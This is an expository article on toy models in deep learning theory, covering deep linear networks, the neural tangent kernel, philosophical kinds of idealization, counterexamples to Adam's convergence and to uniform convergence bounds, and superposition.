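# Toy Models in Deep Learning Science: What Simplified Settings Can Show About Large Neural Networks

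## What is a toy model of a neural network?

A toy model is a deliberately simplified system that researchers study to learn about a more complicated one. The term comes from physics. In deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers, a toy model may be a network with a few adjustable numbers, a dataset generated by a short program, or an artificial environment such as a grid of squares for a program to move through. The more complicated system, called the target, is usually a large trained network, such as the language model behind a chatbot.

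### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function, f(x; θ). It takes an input x, say the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, say the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, most of them called weights. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the patterns that their values track (an edge in a picture, the language of a sentence) are called hidden features. These features form during training, without programmers specifying them.

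Training requires data and a loss. The data pair inputs with desired outputs; for a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. Gradient descent lowers it. A computer works out the gradient ∇L, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

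θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The weights start at random values, and training repeats the step many thousands of times. A network with many weights can reach a low loss on the training data by memorizing its examples, but researchers want it to generalize, which means giving good outputs for inputs absent from the training data. They measure this on test data that they hold back.

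Adding a second weight to a very small network can change how it trains without changing which functions it can compute. Suppose the network f(x) = wx is trained on a single example, where input 1 should give output 2, so the loss is (w − 2)². Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step brings w to 0.4 and the second to 0.72, and the loss falls fastest at the start. The network f(x) = abx can compute the same functions, but it trains differently if a and b both start at 0.01. The gradient for a contains b as a factor, and the gradient for b contains a, so neither weight moves much while both are tiny. The loss falls only from 4.0 to about 3.7 in the first ten steps, then drops below 0.1 in the next six.

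That second network is the smallest example of a deep linear network, a standard toy model that leaves out the nonlinear operations. Its output is a linear function of its input, but its training is still interesting because the output is a nonlinear function of its weights.

### Why anyone needs toy models when every weight is readable

Researchers can observe everything inside a neural network, even though people often call it a black box. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, and can record every weight and gradient at every training step. Few sciences have such access. The paper attributes the difficulty of understanding these networks to complexity rather than opacity. A modern system may have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions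 of tokens, each weight's gradient depends on the other weights, and nobody has found a simple description of the data's structure.

A full record of the two-weight network's training fits on half a page, and a reader can see from it why the loss stalls. The same record for a language model would be just as accurate but almost useless to a human reader. This makes simpler cases appealing. Simon and colleagues compare them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics, since they reveal phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. But Simon and colleagues also expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If they are right, some small networks will behave in ways that large ones do not, perhaps because of the simplifications that make them easy to understand.

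### The Ising model

Physicists' favourite example of a toy model is the Ising model of magnetism. Iron can stay magnetized without an external field, but it loses this magnetization when heated above a critical temperature. Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising published an analysis of it in 1925. *Origins of the Ising model* (de Oliveira, 2025) traces its later history. The model represents each atomic magnet as an arrow that points either up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. A neighbouring pair has energy −J if the two arrows agree and +J if they disagree. At temperature T, an arrangement with total energy E occurs with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. At low temperatures, neighbouring arrows therefore tend to agree. At high temperatures, energy matters less, and the arrows are usually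 disordered because far more arrangements are disordered than ordered.

The target of the Ising model is a real magnet, and the phenomenon is the appearance of magnetization below a critical temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses "phenomenon" for any relatively stable and general feature of the world that interests scientists. In deep learning, a loss that stalls and then drops is a phenomenon. A mechanism, on the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. In the Ising model the parts are arrows, and each tends to align with its neighbours. In the two-weight network the parts are the weights a and b, and each scales the other's gradient. Because a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, a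 researcher has to decide what to explain before deciding which parts matter.

Ising solved the model for a line of arrows and found that the magnetization vanishes as soon as the outside magnetic field does. He correctly concluded that the line is not a magnet, but he also argued, wrongly, that a three-dimensional lattice would not be one. Other physicists tried to identify which simplification was at fault. Werner Heisenberg suggested in a 1928 letter that Ising had included too few neighbours, and in 1932 John van Vleck suspected the two-valued arrows. Wolfgang Pauli, at a conference in 1930, thought that the number of dimensions was what mattered. Rudolf Peierls settled the question in 1936 by showing that a flat lattice, with the same two-valued arrows and the same nearest neighbours, does become ordered at low temperatures. Lars Onsager solved the flat lattice exactly in 1944, for the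 case without an outside field. The three-dimensional model still had no exact solution in January 2026, according to Acharyya, Holovatch and Iglói (2026), in *100 Glorious Years of the Ising Model*, although physicists know its behaviour near the critical temperature very accurately by other means.

The Ising model, the best-known toy model in physics, first led to a correct calculation but a false conclusion about magnets. The false conclusion came from restricting the model to one dimension, while two other drastic simplifications turned out to be harmless.

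### Simplifying the network, the data, or both

Physicists choose their models but get their data from nature, while AI researchers choose both. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu (2026), who trained in physics, uses this difference to classify trained systems by whether the network and the data are each simple or complex. He numbers the four combinations as zones and counts all of them as toy models except a complex network on complex data.

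Much mathematical theory works with a simple network on simple data (Zone 1). Liu's example is *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025). Attention is how a Transformer, the usual architecture of language models, sets the weight of each token in its input; it is sparse when a few tokens get nearly all the weight. In the paper's toy task, the input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d entries, and the correct output depends only on the last one. The network has one layer, with an attention score for each position and a matrix that turns the attended vector into an output. During training, its loss stays on a plateau and then drops sharply. Two variables explain this: how well the matrix matches the correct one, and how much more attention the last position gets than the others. Attention is spread evenly at first, so the matrix gets only a weak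 training signal, and attention gets none until the matrix has begun to improve. After that, each speeds up the other, much as a and b do. The length of the plateau grows roughly as T√d. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a small two-layer Transformer on a more realistic version of the task, the loss still dropped suddenly, but the scaling changed. Quadrupling d roughly doubles the plateau in the toy model, whereas the trend they fitted to the Transformer implies a sixfold increase.

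A complex network can also train on simple data (Zone 2), as in a series of papers called *Physics of Language Models*. In one of them, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained standard language-model architectures from scratch on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a birth date, a birth city, a university and other details, drawn at random from fixed lists. Because the researchers generated the facts, they could calculate that each biography holds about 48 bits of information besides the name. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, enough for 100 million parameters to hold the details of roughly four million people. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to 1 bit. These figures may not apply to very different settings. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for synthetic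 sequences, but it measures total memorization, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can retrieve and use.

Liu's example of a simple network applied to complex data (Zone 3) is a test for symmetry. An equivariant network has a symmetry built into it. For example, if the input picture is rotated, the output rotates with it. If such a network fits a set of measurements well, the measurements probably have that symmetry too. Using the network as a hypothesis about the data in this way is close to ordinary science, and we learn more from it about the data than about large networks.

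The remaining combination, a complex network on complex data (Zone 4), is mainstream AI, such as a large language model trained on web text.

Liu's definition is broad. A full Transformer is hardly simple, but it counts as part of a toy model if its training data are artificial. Liu treats simplicity as a matter of degree along many dimensions, so researchers can move from a toy setting towards a realistic one in steps. His scheme is useful because it requires researchers to state whether they have simplified the network or the data.

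### Small copies, benchmarks and approximations

A small version of a system differs from a toy model in that it keeps the system's design and kind of data and reduces the size, like a model ship in a towing tank. Results from even a faithful copy need interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the water resistance of a ship is not a hundred times that of its 1:100 model, so engineers have to work out the actual relation.

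Small copies of language models can also make it hard to compare architectures. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that noise often hides the differences at a size universities can afford, about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. He instead used artificial tasks that each isolate one ability, such as reasoning or recalling facts, and give clear results in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. These tasks led him to Canon layers, lightweight connections between neighbouring tokens, whose benefit was generally hard to see in the small copies. A sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tested the predictions from these tasks on ordinary text, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and they largely held. In this case the artificial tasks were a better guide than the small copies, though the evidence comes from the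 research programme that designed the tasks.

Benchmarks differ from toy models in purpose. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for scoring systems, and a score need not explain anything. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of two LLaMA models, one with ten times the parameters of the other. On a test of world knowledge, the larger model scored 63.6% and the smaller 48.9%. These scores don't show whether the larger model holds only 1.3 times as much knowledge, because the questions sample an unknown stock of facts. A single dataset can serve both purposes, as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has.

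An approximation describes a system inexactly, while a toy model is a second system that stands in for the first. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives the example of a body falling through a thin medium that resists it slightly. Its speed after time t is gt − gkt²/2 + …, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small friction coefficient. Early in the fall, "speed = gt" is an approximation because it describes that body slightly inexactly. It also exactly describes a different body, one falling in a vacuum. Norton calls this second body an idealization, though the word more often means the false assumption itself, here that there is no friction. A toy model is an idealization in Norton's sense. For example, Zucchet and colleagues' one-layer attention network is a separate system with its own behaviour, whereas the formula they fitted to their Transformer's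 plateaus is an approximation of the Transformer. *Talk about toy models* (2017) distinguishes toy models from both approximations and idealizations, and argues that they can be useful without representing anything, though deep learning researchers normally do have a target in mind.

### Networks as models of the world

Philosophers also use "toy model" in a quite different sense when writing about machine learning. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that the trained networks scientists use as instruments function like toy models of the world. One example is a network that detects melanoma from photographs shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. It works on arrays of colour values that look little like a mole on skin. She compares it with Thomas Schelling's 1971 checkerboard model, in which a simple preference for similar neighbours produces a segregated board. The board resembles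 no real city, yet people draw conclusions about cities from it. Sullivan treats the trained network as a model of the disease, whereas researchers who study toy networks use them as models of the trained networks they want to explain.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez discusses toy models whose target is a trained system. These "toy surrogate models" are short lists of rules or small decision trees that roughly reproduce the outputs of a system too complicated for its users to follow. In one example, researchers extracted a decision tree from a program that sorts patients by their risk of diabetes, and people could then answer questions about which groups were at high risk. The tree only needs to give similar answers to serve that purpose. It may rely on different features from the original, and several different trees may do equally well, so its success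 is little evidence of how the original system works inside or how training produced it.

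## What kinds of simplification are used, and what excuses each?

Researchers who build a toy model usually know that some of its assumptions are false. They often can't tell in advance which false assumptions are harmless, as the Ising model showed, so they need some other reason for adopting them. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) sorted idealizations by these reasons into Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization. Each kind has its own justification, as Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) emphasize in *Idealization*, so each can also fail in its own way.

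This classification depends on why a theorist makes a false assumption, so the same assumption can belong to two kinds. For example, one theorist may assume an infinitely wide network because a finite one is too hard to solve, and another because the exact width seems irrelevant.

### Simplifying now and correcting later

Galilean idealization distorts a system to make the mathematics tractable. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without air resistance. He had no vacuum, so he studied the case with the least resistance he could find and assumed it was close enough. McMullin (1985), in *Galilean Idealization*, defended this practice by arguing that scientists can later put back what they left out. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, read him as saying that theory should offer a principled way to do so, which would show that the idealized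 model was approximately true. A Galilean idealization fails if nobody can find a way to remove it, or if removing it overturns the result instead of refining it. However, Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that scientists can check an idealization without fully reversing it.

Infinite width is a good example from deep learning. The width of a layer is its number of units, or neurons, and no real network has infinitely many. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that training becomes much simpler in this limit if the initial weights have a suitable scale. A linear approximation around the initial weights θ₀ then describes the network throughout training:

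f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The output can still depend on the input x in a complicated way, but it depends on the weights only linearly. A single function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), then governs training:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change, but at infinite width it stays fixed. An infinitely wide network trained with squared loss and small steps therefore makes the same predictions as kernel regression, an older method that predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, as measured by K.

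A wide version of the two-weight network shows why the approximation works. Let f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)x/√n, where every weight starts at a random value of typical size 1. To raise the output for x = 1 by 2, gradient descent changes each weight by only about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000. The linear formula ignores products of two such changes, but together they add only about 0.0001 to the output. The formula fails for the original network, where n = 1 and both weights start at 0.01. It predicts that halving the gap between output and target takes about 17,000 steps, but the real network closes most of the gap in sixteen.

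The NTK has yielded some successful predictions. Simon and colleagues report that, given the structure of the input data, theorists can accurately predict a linearized network's average test error on any target function, and can trace how the architecture makes some functions easier to learn than others. Linearized networks also reproduce double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow. Some evidence suggests that language models stay close to the linearized regime during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. If so, the idealization is nearly accurate for that stage of training.

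The infinite-width limit removes feature learning. The hidden features keep their random initial form, and training only adjusts how the network combines them. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and they call the regime where features change substantially the rich regime. According to Simon and colleagues, linearized models often overestimate how many examples a network needs, because a real network can find the features that matter for its task. Roberts (2021) concludes in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* that infinite width fails as a toy model of deep learning, because such networks behave much like networks without hidden layers.

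*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) argues that this is too strong. In its experiments, the change in each hidden unit vanishes as width grows, but the total change across the layer does not. The wide two-weight network behaves the same way. If 10,000 hidden values each change by 0.01, the vector of all those values moves a distance of about 1. But that vector has a length of about 100, and its relative change still shrinks toward zero as width grows. Whether this counts as feature learning depends on the definition, and researchers disagree about the definition.

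If infinite width is a Galilean idealization, theorists should be able to remove it. Roberts describes trying to do this with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin. They start from the infinite-width answer and add a correction proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of units per layer, then another proportional to 1/N², and so on. At infinite width, the outputs of a randomly initialized network follow a Gaussian distribution, so correlations between pairs of outputs describe them completely. The 1/N correction adds interactions among four units, and the 1/N² correction adds interactions among six. Each correction gives a richer toy model, and the first is enough for features to change during training. With that first correction, however, describing the outputs on 1,000 examples takes on the order of a trillion quantities instead of a million.

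These calculations also showed that the corrections grow in proportion to the depth L, the number of layers, so their size depends on the ratio L/N rather than on the width N alone. Sending N to infinity at a fixed depth makes this ratio zero, and the network behaves as if it were not deep at all. If the ratio is too large, networks that differ only in their random initial weights behave very differently. Roberts therefore expects successful networks to have a small but nonzero ratio. This is close to what McMullin hoped for, because the theory itself shows how to correct the false assumption of infinite width and when the correction matters.

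But the features stay fixed because of the √n scaling, not because of infinite width. If the sum in the wide two-weight network is divided by n instead, each weight has to move by about its own size to produce the same change in output, and infinitely wide networks with this scaling do learn features. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews the mean-field theories of this scaling, which follow the distribution of weights across all units rather than each unit separately. Feature learning depends on output scale in finite networks too. Similarly, the two-valued arrows in Ising's model didn't cause its missing magnetization. Both models combined several simplifications, and theorists needed further calculations to find the one responsible.

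### Leaving out what makes no difference

Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference to a phenomenon, with no expectation of restoring the rest later. Weisberg's example is Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The idealized account assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do, but at low pressure the collisions don't affect the prediction, so we learn from the false assumption that collisions are irrelevant. (The philosopher Robert Batterman uses "minimal model" differently, for a model in the same universality class as the real system.) A minimalist idealization fails if it leaves out something that matters. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the usual test, which is to replace the false assumption with the true one and see whether the predictions change much.

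Deep linear networks are a candidate for this kind of model. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations of training exactly and found that these networks go through long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, much like nonlinear networks in simulations.

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Its task breaks down into modes, each pairing a direction in the inputs with a direction in the outputs. In data about animals, for example, one mode might link the inputs that distinguish birds from fish to the outputs that distinguish them. A mode's strength, s, is how strongly the data link its two directions. The modes come from the singular value decomposition of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs.

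Suppose the first layer carries a mode with strength a and the second with strength b, so that the whole network carries it with strength u = ab. Under suitable assumptions, each mode trains independently of the others:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

The time unit τ depends on the learning rate. These are the equations of the two-weight network, in continuous time. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

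τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is tiny because u multiplies the right-hand side, and it slows again as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the mode reaches half its final strength at time

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, learning half of a mode takes about 1.04τ if its strength is 4 and 3.45τ if its strength is 1. At time 2τ, the network has learned the stronger mode almost completely but only about 5% of the weaker one. A linear network with a single layer would learn half of each mode in about 0.69τ, regardless of its strength. The model therefore isolates the effect of the second layer, which makes learning time depend on a mode's strength.

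The derivation relies on at least six false assumptions. Simon and colleagues mention four: a linear network, whitened inputs, aligned initial weights and continuous-time training. *Neural networks (2023)*, an overview, adds squared loss. The sixth, that the layers are equal, comes from the step that combines the two equations.

| Assumption | What usually happens | Why the derivation needs it |
|---|---|---|
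| The network has no nonlinear operations | Each hidden layer has them | A fixed set of modes describes everything the network computes |
| The loss is squared error | Language models use cross-entropy, a different loss | The training signal is proportional to s − u |
| Inputs are whitened: their components are uncorrelated and have variance 1 | Neighbouring pixels and words are correlated | Modes don't mix through the inputs |
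| Initial weights line up with the task's modes | Initial weights are random | Modes stay separate throughout training |
| Each mode starts equally strong in both layers | The strengths differ | Two equations reduce to one |
| Steps are infinitely small and use all the data | Steps are finite and use small random batches | Training follows a smooth differential equation |

The assumption of infinitely small steps holds up fairly well under the replacement test. For the original two-weight network, where s = 2, u₀ = 0.0001 and τ equals five steps, the formula predicts half strength at 12.4 steps. The real network reaches it between steps 14 and 15, about two steps later, and the plateau remains. Small batches may even strengthen the effect, since Simon and colleagues report that noisier batches increase the tendency to learn some components before others.

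The assumption that the layers start equal is harder to justify. If each mode starts with strength 1 in the first layer and 0.001 in the second, so that u₀ is still 0.001, the equations give half strength after 0.33τ for the stronger mode and 0.60τ for the weaker one. The stronger mode is still learned first, but the plateau disappears because the large first layer gives the second a strong training signal from the start. The equal start is therefore more than a convenience, since the plateau depends on small initial weights in both layers.

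Linearity is harder to test. Simon and colleagues point out that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, which resembles the order in which linear networks learn modes. But modes in this sense exist only for linear functions, so replacing the false assumption of linearity also removes the quantity that the equation describes. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, questions the common assumption that philosophers can split a model into accurate and inaccurate parts and excuse the inaccurate ones as irrelevant. His doubt seems justified here, because we can't keep the modes as the accurate part and dismiss linearity as the inaccurate part when the modes are defined by linear algebra.

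### Keeping several incompatible models

Multiple-models idealization uses several models that contradict each other. It is justified because modelling goals conflict. For instance, a more precise model may be less general. In Weisberg's example, the US National Weather Service uses three models with incompatible assumptions because together they give the most accurate forecasts. Weisberg doesn't expect this practice to produce a single best model.

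Deep learning theory has a collection of this kind. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory they call "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that describe motion. Solvable toy models are one of their five lines of evidence that it is emerging. They use deep linear networks to study training that is nonlinear in the weights, and kernels to study functions that are nonlinear in the inputs.

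The linear network and the kernel model behave in incompatible ways. A linear network has to give opposite outputs for x and −x, so it can never learn |x|, which a suitable kernel can fit. A kernel model trained on squared loss lacks the linear network's plateaus, because the error in each component shrinks fastest at the start. The speed of learning also depends on different things in the two models. Doubling the strength of a mode from 1 to 2 cuts the time a linear network needs to learn half of it from 3.45τ to 1.90τ. Doubling a component of the target does not change the time a kernel model needs to learn half of it, because that time depends only on the kernel and the inputs.

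Some solvable models are nonlinear in both the weights and the inputs, but they cover special cases. One group has random Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only a few directions in the input space. Others describe two-layer networks with squaring as the activation function, networks that learn modular arithmetic, or simplified forms of attention. Simon and colleagues write that each captures part of nonlinear learning, but that no unified framework has emerged.

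By Weisberg's standard, the lack of a unified model is not a failure. It becomes a problem when nobody can say in advance which model applies to a given network, because theorists could then wait for a result and pick whichever model matched it, and no result would count against the set of models. Forecasters can check their models against the next day's weather, but a theorist choosing between a kernel and a feature-learning model needs to know how lazy or rich the target network's training will be. Huang and Deng say there is still no quantitative theory of the crossover between these regimes in realistic networks of finite width.

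Simon and colleagues consider the collection of simplifications unfinished, since they want learning mechanics to describe training, hidden representations and final weights in a single picture. Huang and Deng instead expect "a coherent hierarchy of effective theories", connected at the points where each idealization breaks down. This seems more realistic, but theorists have yet to work out most of those connections.

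### Models of what could happen

Rohwer and Rice argue that biologists also use a fourth kind of idealization, and they note that Weisberg never claimed his list was complete. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Animals of the same species often hold back when they fight. This puzzled biologists because natural selection seemed to favour individuals that fought fiercely. Many biologists explained the restraint by its benefit to the species.

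In the game, two animals compete for a resource worth V. Hawks fight until they are injured or their opponent retreats, while Doves retreat from Hawks and share with other Doves. An injury lowers an animal's payoff by C, which is greater than V. If V = 2 and C = 10, two Hawks average −4 each, a Hawk facing a Dove gets 2 and the Dove nothing, and two Doves get 1 each. Whichever type is rare does better than the other, and the population is stable when a fraction V/C of its members are Hawks, here one in five. Selection among individuals can therefore maintain restraint without selection for the good of the species.

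Maynard Smith and Price's model of restraint falsely assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and random pairing, among other things. Rohwer and Rice call this hypothetical pattern idealization. They argue that it isn't Galilean, because a more realistic model would serve the purpose no better. It isn't minimalist either, because Maynard Smith and Price did not claim to have identified the causes of restraint in any real species, and it isn't multiple-models idealization, because they needed only one model. Rohwer and Rice describe the model as explanatory without being an explanation. It helps us understand restraint by showing that individual selection is compatible with it, but it does not represent how restraint evolved in any actual population.

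This description fits some uses of toy networks better than Weisberg's three kinds do. The two-weight network is a counterexample to the belief that a loss plateau requires nonlinear operations, even if no language model trains in the same way. If a researcher then claims that the interaction between layers causes plateaus in large networks, the two-weight network serves as a minimalist model, and the claim needs evidence from large networks.

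## What can a single toy model establish on its own?

A toy model can refute a general claim by providing a counterexample, as the two-weight network does. It can also show that something can happen (an existence proof) or describe one way a phenomenon could arise (a how-possibly explanation).

A counterexample to "every network does A" is an existence proof of a network that doesn't do A, but it matters only if somebody believed the general claim. A how-possibly explanation must also include a mechanism. None of these results shows how common a behavior or mechanism is in other networks. If a toy network stalls for a certain reason, large networks might stall for that reason always, rarely or never. Likewise, demonstrating that an AI system can misbehave doesn't show how often AI systems do.

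### A convex problem on which Adam fails

Adam is the standard algorithm for training large language models. Like gradient descent, it moves each weight against its gradient g, but it also rescales the step using two running averages:

m(new) = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v(new) = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ(new) = θ − ηm/√v

The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and control how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who invented Adam, published a proof that it converges on convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and has no false minimum to get stuck in.

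Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) refuted this claim in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* with a problem that has one adjustable number, x, between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx on every third step and −x on the other two, where C is greater than 2. The losses over each three-step cycle add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam goes to x = +1, the worst allowed value.

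When C = 10, plain gradient descent would move x by −10η and then twice by +η, for a total of −8η in the right direction. Adam divides each gradient by √v, and because β₂ is only about 0.01, v depends almost entirely on the latest gradient. The division therefore removes most of the large gradient's extra size, and the three steps are about −1.00η, +0.71η and +1.00η. Each cycle moves x by about 0.70η in the wrong direction. If β₂ is close to 1 instead, v stays near 34, the average squared gradient, and each cycle moves x by about −1.4η, in the right direction.

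Reddi and colleagues also proved that Adam can fail at the usual settings, where β₂ is far from 0.01. For any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, a condition the usual settings meet, they could construct a convex problem on which Adam fails. They also found the error in the original proof, which assumed that Adam's effective step size never grows. It grows when a large gradient's contribution to v decays. Their modified algorithm, AMSGrad, uses the largest v so far in place of the current one, and they proved that it converges on convex problems.

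Unmodified Adam nevertheless remained the default. In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how this fits with the counterexample. Reddi and colleagues fixed the settings and then chose a problem on which Adam fails, whereas practitioners tune the settings for a given problem. For a broad class of problems, Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam approaches a point where the gradient is zero, or at least a neighbourhood of such points, once β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem. With a small β₂, it can diverge to infinity. Every problem in this class therefore has settings that work, even though no setting works on every problem.

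The proof requires a larger β₂ for smaller batches. In experiments cited with the proof, the best β₂ for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above. The original counterexample gave no estimate of how often Adam fails in practice. The advice to use a larger β₂ for smaller batches required further theory and tests on large models.

### A learning problem that defeats uniform convergence

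Learning theorists try to explain generalization by bounding the gap between a network's test error and its training error. Most of their bounds rely on uniform convergence: they take a class of networks that includes the trained one and show that, for nearly every training set, no network in the class has a large gap. A smaller class gives a tighter bound, so theorists look for classes that contain only the kinds of network gradient descent tends to find.

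In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how some published generalization bounds behave on networks trained on MNIST one example at a time. Doubling the training set cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60%. They then constructed a case in which no choice of hypothesis class can solve this problem.

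The toy model is a linear classifier with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A few input coordinates depend on the label and equal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m and m is the number of training examples. The other D coordinates are random noise with a squared length of about 32. The weights start at zero, and training adds y times each input to them. The weights on the label-dependent coordinates become 2mu, and the weights on the noise coordinates become the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label.

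For a new input, the clue contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the output, and the noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(m/D). If D is far larger than m, the noise term is negligible and the classifier gets nearly every test input right. But on a training example, the classifier has also stored that example's noise, which contributes about 32y. If we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

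The reversed training set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad set. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tiny upper limit on the test error of every classifier in the class. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces. Since no error can exceed 1, such a bound is nearly useless.

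They found the same pattern in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every one of the moved points. They measured this on trained networks, without a full mathematical analysis of training.

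Reddi and colleagues refuted a published theorem, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter argued against the hope that uniform convergence would explain generalization once theorists fully accounted for the kinds of solutions gradient descent tends to find. Their result rules this out in the settings they studied, but only for two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, as existing techniques do. Uniform convergence might still explain generalization in networks trained with an explicit penalty on large weights. They only conjectured that deep networks in general combine a simple overall fit with the same kind of harmless, fine-grained irregularity.

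Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the counterexample but used uniform convergence indirectly. They applied it to a surrogate, a second predictor that behaves much like the learned one but belongs to a class where uniform convergence holds, and then bounded the differences between the two separately. In an example based on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they obtained the surrogate by discarding a few bits of information about the training data. Uniform convergence can thus explain part of a classifier's generalization even when it doesn't apply to that classifier directly.

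The claims that these two counterexamples refute were broad enough to cover a loss that cycles through three straight lines and data made almost entirely of noise. The counterexamples are therefore valid, even though nobody trains a language model under either condition. A theorist can respond by narrowing the claims to exclude such cases, but somebody then has to test the narrower claims separately.

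### Two features in one dimension

The best-known existence proof from a toy model in deep learning concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than its hidden layer has dimensions. Researchers had suspected that superposition explains polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show that superposition occurs at all in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Wᵀ is the weight matrix W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

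*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. They share one dimension with weights +1 and −1, so the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. With all biases at zero, the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always output 0 for the second.

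| Features present | Probability | h when sharing | Outputs when sharing | Squared error when sharing | Squared error when storing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 1 |

Sharing fails only when both features are present, so its expected squared error is 2p², where p is the probability that each feature appears. Storing only one feature loses the other whenever it appears, so the expected squared error is p. Sharing is better when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2. If each feature appears 1% of the time, the expected squared error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 with only one feature stored, which is fifty times as large.

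The ReLU is essential to this result. Without it, the first feature alone would produce the outputs 1 and −1, and the −1 would count as an error. The expected error from sharing would rise to 2p, which is always worse than p. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the two features interfere only when they occur together, which is rare if both are sparse.

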